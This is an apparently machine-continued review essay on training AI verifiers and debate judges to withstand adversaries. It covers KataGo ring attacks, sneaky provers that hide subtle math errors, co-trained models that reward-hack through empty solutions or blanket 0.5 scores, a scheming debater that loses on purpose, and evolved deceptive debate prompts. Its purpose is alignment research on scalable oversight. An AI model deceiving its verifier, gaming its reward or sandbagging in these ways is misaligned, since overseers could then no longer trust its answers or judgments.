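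The number of tricks a deceiver has depends partly on how the judge groups them. A person would have seen the ring attacks in all nine rounds as one trick, but each was new to the network. This weakens the argument that each caught lie rules out a whole family of similar lies, because the network learned to catch several ring attacks and still missed the next.

One rule ended the passing trick, and Wang and colleagues checked that their second adversary won no games that way. People wrote that rule after they understood what had gone wrong, whereas the network had to generalize from examples of rings. A judge who can follow an explanation, as people and language models can, might therefore need fewer rounds than KataGo. The Go experiments can't settle this, because nobody could explain anything to KataGo.

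Each round also taught the defender about only a narrow range of attacks, because once an adversary found one winning variant, its training gave it little incentive to find others. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might produce a fully robust program, because defending against any particular attack took little compute. Wu is less optimistic. Rings and the groups around them can differ in size, in the number of empty points next to them and in how they interact with other groups, and he thinks the training examples will always miss some combination.

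### What the cost of attack and defense measures

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defender took 282. Breaking the defense took about 18 times as much compute as repairing it, which makes the defender seem well ahead.

But a repair has to wait until someone finds the attack. Developers who want to fix weaknesses before an enemy discovers them must run both sides, which here took about 600 GPU-days per round, 95 percent of it for the attacks. The ratio also leaves out the time between the attack and the repair, when the current defender loses however little compute the repair will take.

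A steep rise in the compute needed for each new attack would be a better sign of progress. The first attack took 238 GPU-days and the ninth took 1,005, an average increase of about 20 percent per round. If the compute had doubled every round, the ninth attack would have taken about 61,000 GPU-days. The 20 percent figure is rough because the researchers did not hold every adversary to the same standard.

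The defenders in rounds 5, 6 and 8 held off the adversaries trained against them. The round 5 adversary trained for 862 GPU-days without getting past 32 visits, whereas the first adversary reached 1,024 visits in 238 GPU-days. But the ninth adversary beat all the earlier defenders, including these three. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the adversaries in those three rounds got stuck refining a poor attack, and that the defenders they faced were no safer than the last defender.

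Another measure is the attacker's total cost as a share of the defender's. The natural benchmark is 100 percent, because anyone who spends as much as the defender's developers can train an equally strong program and win half the games.

| Adversary | Cost as a share of the defender's | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, against undefended KataGo | 10% | not given | 97% |
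| Ninth, against the final defender | 26% | not given | 59% |
| New adversary, against the final defender | 5% | 81% | 4% |

The 26 percent is 7,337 GPU-days out of 28,296. The 7,337 covers training the original adversary and all nine rounds of further training. The total of 28,296 covers KataGo's original training and all the compute used in the experiment before the ninth adversary, including the first eight adversaries. By this measure, winning at 4,096 visits took more compute after the defense, and the wins became less frequent.

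Any such figure is only an upper limit on the resources needed to break the defense, because a method that needs less than the successful attack used may exist.

### More search helps, but not against every attack

The best evidence for the defender is how much it gained from more search. The new adversary won 81 percent of games when the defender used 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096, and the adversary's progress had stalled by the end of training. Tseng and colleagues trained one more adversary, which began each game by passing for several moves, and its win rate fell from 91 to 5 percent over the same range. Undefended KataGo had gained far less from search and still lost 72 percent of games with 10 million visits.

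The summary *Beyond the Board* (2024) concludes that finding new attacks takes more computing power than it did against an undefended KataGo. This also seems to depend on the amount of search. At 256 visits, the new adversary won more than 60 percent of games after 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original adversary learned to beat the undefended program.

Extra search also helped much less against the ninth adversary. Increasing the visits from 4,096 to 65,536 reduced its wins only from 59 to 42 percent. No round of training had reached even 4,096 visits, so the researchers could not tell in advance which attacks would survive the extra search. Giving a judge more time to check each argument might likewise defeat some deceptions and leave others mostly intact.

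### Where the matter stands

Wu once suggested that the weakness might come from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighborhoods and so might miss large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. The program reached professional strength, but an adversary trained further against it won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

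Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a more encouraging result by combining the two types of network. They had programs play the original adversary 720 times from 24 openings that already contained a ring. A purely convolutional network lost 70.4 percent of these games, and the combined network lost 23.9 percent. But they did not train a new adversary against the combined network, and KataGo's May 2023 version had also done well against the original adversary before losing almost half its games to a successor.

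The KataGo project has since released transformer networks of its own. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, describes them as significantly stronger. No published experiment appears to have trained new adversaries against them, so the 2024 results remain the best evidence on how well KataGo resists an attacker that adapts. Wu says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge. He still considers the research problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on the rare configurations that remain.

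## A small verifier trained against helpful and sneaky provers

A *prover-verifier game* is closer to the original question than KataGo, which had to choose good moves but never had to judge a claim. A prover model argues for an answer, a weaker verifier model judges it, and both keep learning. OpenAI trained language models this way in 2024, and most of its verifiers became harder to fool from round to round.

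### Who commits first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to say yes, even when the correct answer is no. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and oppose each other when it is no. The goal is a verifier that is complete and sound.

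Whether an equilibrium has these properties depends on the order in which the players choose their strategies and when they see the question. Anil and colleagues worked through all eight possible orders.

| Order | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier chooses first and sees the question only afterwards (2 orders) | Yes | Nothing |
| Both choose at once, then see the question | No, only some | Verifier ignores the prover |
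| Prover chooses, then verifier, then they see the question | No | Prover withholds its evidence |
| Verifier sees the question before choosing (4 orders) | No | Verifier answers without checking anything |

If the verifier sees the question before choosing a strategy, it does best to always say yes or always say no, whichever is right for that question. It then has no reason to learn how to check a proof. If both players choose simultaneously, a verifier that ignores all proofs and a prover that sends only noise are in equilibrium, because neither gains by changing alone.

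The prover's reason for withholding evidence is less obvious. Suppose the correct answer is yes half the time, and the prover can show a genuine proof only in those cases. Its loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the verifier gives to yes. If the prover commits to showing every proof it has, the verifier learns to say yes only when it sees a proof, so the prover's loss is zero on half the questions and infinite on the other half. If it commits to never showing a proof, the verifier can only guess, so p is ½ and the loss is 1 on every question, which is a lower average loss than if it showed its proofs.

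If the verifier commits first to answering yes only when it receives a proof, the prover gains nothing by withholding its proofs, so it provides them. Committing first helps the verifier just as it helped the judge who announced that she would check 26 percent of claims.

But the theorem assumes that a complete and sound verifier exists (∃J ∀a in the earlier notation) and shows that the game rewards the verifier for becoming that J. It does not establish whether a small network can be such a judge, or whether training would find it.

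Anil and colleagues tested the idea on small images, each containing a red or a blue plus sign. The verifier could look at only part of the image, and the prover suggested where. The prover always argued that the plus was blue. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and attacked it, either by training the prover further or by optimizing its messages directly. At least 99 percent of the verifier's yes answers were still correct. A verifier that had trained with an always helpful prover failed completely under these attacks.

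These are best-case figures. The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and the researchers reported its best moment in the best of four runs.

### What the later theorems assume

Kirchner and colleagues extended the game to written solutions. A helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover tries to write incorrect ones that also convince it. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier moving first is necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness. At such an equilibrium, the verifier correctly judges every solution it receives. If it would give any wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover would switch to that solution, and the verifier would no longer judge every solution correctly.

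This argument requires a sneaky prover that can produce any solution, including any the verifier would misjudge. A real language model can produce only some solutions and finds only some of those in training, so a verifier may look perfect because nobody has found its errors yet. The proof also assumes that an error-free verifier is available. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't match the assumption about provers and that training isn't guaranteed to find the equilibrium.

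Another problem, which Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) point out in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, is that the link between equilibria and reliable proofs in the 2021 game no longer holds once the verifier may sometimes accept a false claim. One reason is that the game penalizes the verifier's average error. Suppose one verifier accepts every true claim and accepts each false claim with a probability of 60 percent. Another judges 99 percent of questions correctly but can always be fooled on the other 1 percent. The second has the lower average error, yet a deceiver who knows which questions those are can fool it every time. Repeating the test would let the first verifier catch a liar but would not help the second.

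Hammond and Adam-Day therefore penalize the verifier for its error on the worst true claim plus its error on the worst false claim. They prove that the game's approximate verifier-first equilibria are exactly the valid proof systems, meaning those in which the two errors add up to less than 1. However, they set the tolerance for "approximate" in a way that makes this true almost by definition. The difficult part is training on the worst case, since nobody knows in advance which claim that is.

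They also trained GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier to decide whether short programs contained a bug. In the two best versions of the game, the verifier was about 11 percent more accurate than one trained alone. But training kept only conversations that ended in a correct verdict, which made some verifiers that already rejected too many programs reject even more. Replacing some of the verdicts with the true answer during training greatly reduced this problem.

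### OpenAI's training loop

Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school math problems whose answers they knew. The provers and verifiers came from the GPT-4 family, and the researchers measured their size by the computing power used to pretrain them. They trained the prover on one half of the problems and the verifier on the other half. Each round had two phases:

1. They trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem. In the first round, called round 0, all the solutions came from the base prover, which made ordinary mistakes. Later rounds mixed in solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds. Half of the solutions from each prover were correct.
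2. They froze the verifier and trained the prover by reinforcement learning. One model played both roles, and its instructions told it whether to be helpful or sneaky. The sneaky instructions asked for a subtle flaw, supposedly to help a student understand the problem better.

Both models went back to their original weights for the next round. The verifier trained on the same number of solutions per problem in every round, so any improvement had to come from the choice of solutions. This is a form of replay, which protects the verifier against cycling.

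The prover's reward depended on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem in the same role. A correct solution suits the helpful role, and an incorrect one suits the sneaky role. The reward R was

R = V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution suits the role,
R = −V′ if V′ > 0 and it doesn't,
R = −1 if V′ ≤ 0.

For example, a helpful prover earns 0.4 for a correct solution that scores 0.4 above average and −0.4 for an incorrect one with the same score. It earns −1 for a correct solution that scores below average, so it can lose more reward by failing to convince the verifier than by being wrong. This departs from the theorem, which requires every solution that suits the prover's role to earn more than every solution that doesn't.

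The loop also only approximates a verifier that moves first. Such a verifier would anticipate the prover's response, whereas this one learns from how earlier provers responded to earlier verifiers. Hammond and Adam-Day describe updates that account for the prover's response in advance, but the exact calculation is infeasible for large provers, and they did not use such updates in their own experiments.

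### Attacks take longer

The sneaky prover could easily fool the verifier at first. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) explains that an exploit from one round no longer worked on the next verifier, which had trained on it, so the prover had to look for a new exploit.

To test the verifiers more widely, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers that played only the sneaky role. They used three rewards: the one above, one that put more weight on suiting the role, and the verifier's score alone. They counted the training steps each attack needed to succeed. With either role-based reward, an attack counted as successful once 95 percent of the prover's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. With the score alone, the threshold was fewer than 20 percent of solutions being correct.

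Verifiers from later rounds generally took more steps to attack, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. No attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier one hundredth of the prover's size after round 0. A verifier one thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

This is better evidence of carry-over than the Go experiments, because the verifiers resisted provers they had not trained on. But the new provers weren't very different from the old ones. They wrote solutions to the same kind of problem, and grade-school math allows fewer kinds of mistake than most subjects. The attacks also stopped after 8,000 steps, and in Go, some defenders held off the adversaries trained against them but lost to a later one. Kirchner and colleagues say that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover, and that a fuller evaluation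 would include other common attacks, such as ones that use the verifier's weights.

Still, a prover that trains on the verifier's scores is a much harder test than one that only follows instructions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports a test of the easier kind, in which the prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, defended wrong answers to difficult science questions for up to 12 rounds. The verifier was the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, with no special training. The prover fooled it in 12 of 198 conversations. When the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defense should stay convincing, the number rose to 18. A prover that trained on the verdicts could learn to repeat whatever had worked in those 18 conversations.

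### The lies that survive are subtler

An early sneaky solution adds 45 and 90 minutes and gets 110. One from round 3 is about two people who share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet. Its only mistake is to divide 1,150 by 400 and get 3.25 instead of 2.875, which leads to each person paying $100 for four gallons instead of $75 for three.

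Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. The worst portion of a solution scored very low in every round, but the average portion scored higher in later rounds. The flaws had become more localized, so a spot check is less likely to find them.

The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch. In a pilot study, ten people had one minute to judge each solution, and their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the training rounds. The researchers call this study potentially flawed because participants saw the solutions in order of training round over about a month. Fatigue could have exaggerated the decline, while practice would have hidden some of it.

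The main study was larger and better controlled, but it did not include solutions from the sneaky prover. Its 71 participants made about 16,000 judgments, each within 45 seconds. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as its training went on. By contrast, OpenAI reports that after a prover was trained only to get correct answers, people judging its solutions in a hurry made nearly twice as many errors as before.

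Training against a small verifier made honest solutions easier for people to check and probably made the remaining lies harder to spot. If the verifier screens solutions first, a person sees fewer lies but has to catch the subtlest ones.

### Why the verifier's size matters

The loop worked only when the verifier was much smaller than the prover, but not too small.

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | What happened |
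|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable, and the prover became weak and hard to understand |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Training worked |
| Equal | The verifier stopped becoming more robust, and the prover became accurate but hard to understand |

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the smallest verifier may have been unable to check the solutions. One of its provers' solutions turns a problem about a father's age into a sum of money and repeats "this means" over and over.

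The failure at equal size is more surprising, because a verifier as capable as the prover should have the advantage if checking is easier than producing. The researchers' explanation is that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. This explanation has to depend on similarity rather than capacity, because a prover a thousand times larger than its verifier also has more than enough capacity to model it.

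An experiment with a single model in both roles fits this explanation. According to *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model that grades its own work may be most overconfident about the responses it finds easiest to produce. When a model trained on its own grades without safeguards, its score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points in 400 steps, which the paper calls "always-yes collapse". But similarity isn't the only cause here. Because the model and its judge share weights, training can also raise the model's reward by making the judge more lenient.

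The size effect could also be partly due to tuning. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mix of old and new solutions for a verifier one thousandth of the prover's size and used the same mix for verifiers of all other sizes. They say they can't rule out that different settings would have worked for the very small and very large verifiers.

### When the verifier learns to recognize the liar

The researchers also ran the whole loop with the reward that puts more weight on suiting the role. A solution that suited the role earned the verifier's score, and any other earned −2, lower than nearly every score. This reward matches the theorem's requirements better than the main reward does, but it worked worse. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to succeed fell from round 1 to round 3 and began to rise only in round 5.

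Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different writing styles. Nearly all the sneaky solutions are wrong and most of the helpful ones are right, so a verifier can score well in training by recognizing which prover wrote a solution, without checking the math.

To check for this, they trained a very small classifier to tell the two provers apart. With the main reward, it was almost perfect by the end of the first round but little better than chance by the last. With the role-first reward, it told them apart easily throughout training.

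In this case the labels were right, but the verifier still learned to spot a style rather than errors. A deceiver can change its style without making its lies any better. For the verifier's training to generalize, the examples have to include lies that resemble honest solutions in everything but the error. The sneaky prover produces such lies only if its reward makes it imitate the helpful one.

The researchers also tried a version without roles, in which the prover's only reward was the verifier's score. They stopped each round when fewer than 20 percent of the prover's solutions were correct and added them to the verifier's training data. Later verifiers generally withstood this kind of training for longer, but only sometimes became more robust to the two role-based attacks.

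### Who told the verifier it was wrong?

All these verifiers learned from ground-truth labels. A program labeled each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one, and the same label determined whether the solution fit the prover's role. A solution with faulty reasoning but a correct final answer therefore counted as correct.

The game also has no critic. The verifier sees one solution at a time, whereas a debate judge hears both sides. Nobody points out the mistake in the paint problem, and the verifier learns only that the solution is wrong. The labels thus replace two steps of the argument for truth, in which a critic finds the flaw and the judge recognizes it. The experiment tests whether what the verifier learns carries over when every example is reliably labeled, which is the most favorable case for the judge.

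If hurried people had supplied the labels instead, they would have marked some of the subtle lies from later rounds as correct, and the verifier would have learned to accept more like them. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less relevant where true answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They hope that training on a variety of subjects with known answers would carry over to subjects without them, but they trained on only one dataset and didn't test this.

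### Separating the solver from the explainer

The helpful prover produced clear solutions, but OpenAI reports that its accuracy improved only half as much as that of a prover trained just to get correct answers. The researchers call this shortfall the *legibility tax*.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid this tax by dividing the work between two models, a solver and a translator. They first train the solver only to get correct answers, then leave it unchanged. The translator rewrites the solver's work so that the verifier can check it. It must keep the solver's answer in its faithful role, while in its sneaky role it sees the true answer and argues for a different one.

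When the solver's answer is wrong, the faithful translator still has to keep it. Training then penalizes the translator for scoring well above average with the verifier, so it has no incentive to make the wrong answer look convincing.

| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

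The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The comparison with the ordinary game is less clear. Kim and Lee ran that game themselves, and they note that its prover may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason privately before writing its proof. The solver had no restrictions on how it worked through the problem.

Their evidence about the arms race is thin. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing lies in the second round than in the first, but they report only two rounds. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. The verifier had 1.5 billion parameters and the translator had 7 billion, a much smaller gap than the thousandfold difference in OpenAI's main experiment. With a verifier of 0.5 billion parameters, they saw little improvement in the solutions' readability. The right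 size for a verifier therefore probably depends on what it checks as well as on its size relative to the prover.

### When solver and verifier help each other cheat

A co-trained judge can also fail when nobody is trying to fool it. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write programs and to judge them in pairs, using test cases to determine the true verdicts. The model's objective summed the rewards for writing correct programs and for judging them accurately, which led to two ways of cheating.

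Singh and colleagues describe an "Empty Solution Loop", in which the model writes empty or obviously broken programs. These earn no reward as solutions, but they are very easy to judge. If the model writes two empty programs and gives both a score of 0, it earns the full reward for judging. The verifier's accuracy looks excellent because the verifier has nothing difficult to judge. Singh and colleagues prevent this by training the verifier only on pairs that include at least one correct program.

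The other way of cheating, "Safe Bet Collapse", is to give every program a score of 0.5. The true score is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, so if the reward were 1 minus the distance from the true score, always answering 0.5 would guarantee half the maximum reward without any judgment. The researchers therefore reward a score only if it is within 0.2 of the true score.

With both safeguards, the model trained to write and judge programs together solved up to 8.7 percentage points more problems on the first try than one trained only to write them. It also chose better among its own programs than a model trained to judge on a fixed set of older programs. A verifier thus gains from training on what the solver currently writes, as long as the solver can't earn reward by making its work easier to judge.

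## Debaters and a judge trained together on reading questions

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic trained a debater and a judge together. The judge read an argument for each of two answers, whereas OpenAI's verifiers read one solution at a time, with no opposing argument. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes the experiment, which is still the most direct test of a debate judge that keeps learning.

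### Two arguments about a passage the judge can't see

The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Radhakrishnan kept two answers to each question, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. The debater read the passage and wrote an argument for each answer. The judge saw the question, the answers and the arguments, but not the passage. Both models started from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2, so the judge had less information than the debater but similar ability.

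The reward for each argument was the judge's log-odds in favor of the answer it defended. If the judge gave the wrong answer an 80 percent chance of being right, the argument for it received ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and the argument for the correct answer received −1.39. These rewards trained the debater to write more arguments like the misleading one. But the judge trained on the correct answers to some of the same questions, which taught it to give such arguments less weight.

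Irving and colleagues objected that training a judge this way assumes knowledge of the truth. Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham's research plan for the experiment accepts that assumption during training and relies on the judge's skills carrying over to other tasks. Radhakrishnan proposed testing this by training the judge on many tasks with known answers, freezing it, and then training the debater on a new task to see whether the judge still finds the truth. The 2023 experiment used only one kind of task, so it didn't include this test.

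The plan also drops the structure of the 2018 game, which narrowed a dispute to a single point. The judge instead weighs the whole exchange and learns from experience which ways of arguing to trust. This makes a debate depend less on one disputed point, but settling some questions may become impossible or require an extreme amount of resources.

### The judge got better at using the arguments

Radhakrishnan trained the models on 1,586 questions and tested them on another 500. As a control, a "blind" judge trained on the same questions and answers without seeing any arguments.

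| Training step | Judge's accuracy | Blind judge's accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 |

Random guessing would score 50 percent, so the wording of the questions and answers evidently revealed a lot about which answer was right. But the blind judge didn't improve on new questions, which suggests that the other judge had learned something about arguments and not just about how QuALITY's questions are written. By step 50, the arguments had closed about a third of the gap between the blind judge's score and a perfect score.

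The gain is modest. The update gives no error bars, but an accuracy near 75 percent on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. Because all the judges faced the same questions, the comparison between them is more reliable than that standard error implies.

Each judge heard debaters from different stages of training, and each debater faced an equally strong opponent. Some debaters also wrote several arguments and submitted the one the judge found most convincing. The strongest debater, from training step 50, chose from 16 arguments. This put some pressure on the judge, but a search through 16 arguments will rarely find an error that occurs once in a thousand arguments.

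The clearest sign that co-training helped comes from Radhakrishnan's replies to readers. In early runs with a frozen judge, the debater learned a stock opening for its false arguments. It would concede that the correct answer seemed right at first glance, then claim that a closer look favored the other one. This worked on the frozen judge but stopped being a problem once the judge was training too. That makes sense, because a judge trained on the correct answers can learn that this opening mostly introduces wrong ones. But such a lie is very easy to learn from, and the judge could have learned to spot the phrase without getting better at weighing evidence.

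### Stronger debaters did not clearly help

If lying is harder than refuting a lie, a judge should become more accurate as both debaters improve. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern on QuALITY without training the debaters. Debaters had an advantage when they argued for the correct answer, and the advantage grew with their persuasiveness.

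Training and choosing among several arguments both made Radhakrishnan's debaters more persuasive. But the judge's accuracy showed no strong trend as two equally matched debaters improved. The simplest reading is that training helped the false arguments about as much as the true ones, and that the judge's gains came from its own training on correct answers. Radhakrishnan thought the lack of a strong trend probably reflected the models' limited abilities at the time, and was unsure whether it should count heavily against debate.

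Judges' accuracy fell sharply when the dishonest debater was the stronger one. The judge from step 50 was noticeably less affected than the earlier ones, but its accuracy also fell.

The Elo formula gives a rough estimate of how much stronger a dishonest debater can be before the judge does no better than chance. If arguing for the right answer adds a fixed number of points to a debater's rating, the trained judge's 77.7 percent accuracy between equal debaters corresponds to an advantage of 217 points, compared with 174 for the judge at step 0. A dishonest debater rated 217 points higher would therefore reduce the trained judge's accuracy to 50 percent. The blind judge's 67 percent accuracy, reached without hearing any arguments, corresponds to 123 points, which is more than half of the trained judge's 217.

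Using one model for both sides normally prevents such a mismatch. But a model that schemes against its overseers could argue badly for the true answer on purpose so that the false one wins. Radhakrishnan listed a test against such models as a possible next step.

### Genuine quotations in support of a false answer

The debater had to mark its quotations, and a program checked whether each one appeared in the passage. The judge was told to trust only the verified ones. This rules out the easiest lie in a reading task, inventing a quotation, but a debater can still mislead with real ones.

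One published debate asks where a character called Dan takes another called Blote. The choices are a time machine factory and a prison, and the prison is correct. The debater arguing for the factory quotes passages in which Dan finds "Time, Incorporated" in a directory and Blote admires what he thinks is the assembly area. The program verified all of these quotations. The debater arguing for the prison relies on a passage about a barred door and a place "where they do time", which the program marked as unverified. The check treated small copying errors like invented quotations, so it could discredit an honest debater's best evidence.

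The debater for the prison also couldn't answer the line about the assembly area, because neither side saw the other's argument. Each wrote a single opening statement and tried to anticipate objections. Radhakrishnan chose this format because models in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents. The format hardly tests whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The judge also had to reach a verdict every time. The original plan lets the judge leave a debate undecided when neither side makes a complete case, partly as a defense against obfuscated arguments.

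Fifty training steps are also too few to show how the arms race would end. A reader asked whether the debater had begun writing strange text that tricked the judge. Radhakrishnan had not seen any, but warned that it could appear with more training.

### Training the judge first

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the judge first and then the debaters. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo to predict the verdicts human judges had given in earlier experiments. They then froze this judge and trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to win debates against itself. Each debater gave an opening speech, read the opponent's, and then gave a second speech.

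The judge needed training because the original GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident and agreed too often. When it judged a *consultant*, a model arguing for an assigned answer with no opponent, it agreed 72 percent of the time, though that answer was correct only half the time.

The fully trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5 percent of debates. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when judging debates between two copies of the trained debater than between two copies of the starting version. Training consultants to be more persuasive produced no such gain. The debaters' rewards depended only on the judge's confidence, so their training did not use the correct answers.

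This looks like the trend that was missing from Anthropic's results, but it probably didn't come from refutation. Arnesen and colleagues compared what the judge could do with different sets of arguments:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
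| A debate | 77% |

Most of the improvement over a single consultant came from hearing both sides. The verdicts were as accurate when each side gave one speech, without seeing the other's case or being able to reply, as when each side gave two.

Training did change the amount of evidence. The trained debaters quoted 96 percent more words from the story than the starting version did, while the trained consultants quoted 70 percent fewer. In Anthropic's experiment, the amount of quotation stayed roughly constant. This may explain why accuracy rose in the first experiment but not clearly in Anthropic's, since a judge who can't see the story does better when she is shown more of it.

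The debaters showed little sign of exploiting quirks of their frozen judge. Their win rates under the trained judge and under an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. Having an opponent may have helped prevent this, because a bare assertion looks worse beside a speech full of evidence. But the models were small and had only two rounds of training. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, one of the paper's three authors, says that models are still not very good at judging or debating. He adds that Google DeepMind tried debate on tasks without a hidden text and did not get positive results.

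### Breeding persuasive strategies

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) evolved the debaters' instructions and left the models' weights unchanged. The researchers began with 35 short prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception ("You lie", "You invent data"). Debaters using these prompts competed on QuALITY before an untrained judge. After each of 20 generations, the researchers discarded the lower-rated half of each family, except in a deliberately inept family, where they kept the lower-rated half. A language model then wrote variants of the prompts they kept.

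In one set of runs, a prompt's Elo rating and the judge's accuracy on test questions correlated at 0.892. This is limited evidence that the arms race favors the truth, because it comes from just ten questions and a 7-billion-parameter model. The correlation also covers all the families, apparently including the one bred to argue badly, so much of it could reflect the difference between incompetent and competent debating rather than the effect of good debaters getting better.

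Reedi and colleagues also evolved pairs of prompts that scored points when the judge chose the correct answer. The gap between accuracy on training questions and on new ones was up to 13.94 percentage points smaller for the prompts evolved to win, and these often did as well as or better than the others on new questions. One likely reason is that rewarding prompts only for winning doesn't use the correct answers, so the prompts have less opportunity to fit them.

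The ratings over time are less reassuring. In an example with 100 questions, the rational prompts improved fastest at first and led for most of the run, but the deceptive prompts overtook them in the last two generations. Two generations are too few to establish a trend, but the order fits the argument that a judge who never learns favors the deceiver, because honest methods do well only until the search finds something that works better on that judge. Reedi and colleagues conclude that rewarding persuasion alone can encourage deception.

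### Few successors

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Anthropic's design with newer models, a longer run or debaters who reply to each other. Kenton and colleagues trained much stronger debaters in 2026, but they kept their judge frozen through long reinforcement-learning runs. They cite Radhakrishnan, and Arnesen and colleagues, as the prior work on training debaters.

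The closest successor is Guan and Hou's attempt at prover-estimator debate, which also used QuALITY. Neither of their models learned much, so there was little of an arms race to observe. They recommend first training the estimator until its probabilities are reliable, then letting the prover adapt to it, and then alternating updates between the two. This would combine Arnesen and colleagues' order of training with Anthropic's continuing updates.

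In *Beyond Risk Cues*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained both the debaters and the judge in a system for detecting scam videos, but only once each. They first taught a model to argue as prosecution or defense by having it imitate the GPT-5.5 arguments that best misled another model. They then trained the judge on debates from the resulting debaters. To keep these debates realistic, they split the training videos in half and had a debater trained on each half argue about the other. The judge became harder to mislead with genuine evidence taken out of context. But the debaters never trained against this judge, so they had no chance to look for its remaining errors. The judge could also check their arguments against the video.

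Researchers have begun to train judges without using correct answers. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside one model that sets tasks and another that solves them. The judge learns from pairs of responses whose ranking doesn't depend on its own scores. Some rankings are based on the two models' different roles, and others on the improvement from breaking a hard task into easier parts. This avoids the danger of a judge learning from its own mistakes, but it isn't a debate, and a debater rewarded for defending a false answer could break a hard task into parts just as well.

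## When the judge stays fixed and the critic learns to discredit true answers

A critic that trains against a frozen judge can get better at discrediting true claims, while the judge never learns to resist. In 2026, two research groups trained a solver and a critic against frozen judges on math problems. They knew the answers, so they could measure how often the judges rejected a correct solution.

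### A stronger solver and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the larger experiment in August 2026. A solver called Alice writes a solution to a competition-style math problem, and a critic called Bob argues that it is wrong. The judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both Alice and Bob, and the judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge gives eight independent verdicts on each debate. If six of them favor Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Both players can reason privately at any length, but Bob's written critique is limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

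Working alone, the judge solves 66.7 percent of the test problems. Alice starts slightly below that level but soon overtakes the judge, which then has to supervise a better solver than itself. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first answer. Bob's purpose is to make the training signal more accurate.

The researchers compared debate with two ways of training the solver alone, one using the judge's verdicts and one using the known answers.

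| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Solver alone, judge's verdicts | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while reward keeps rising |
| Solver and critic, judge's verdicts | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near the peak |
| Solver alone, known answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth. The gain was only two percentage points, based on four debate runs and three solver-only runs. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9 percent, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

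What happens after the peak matters more, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked. They need a method that does little damage if they train for too long.

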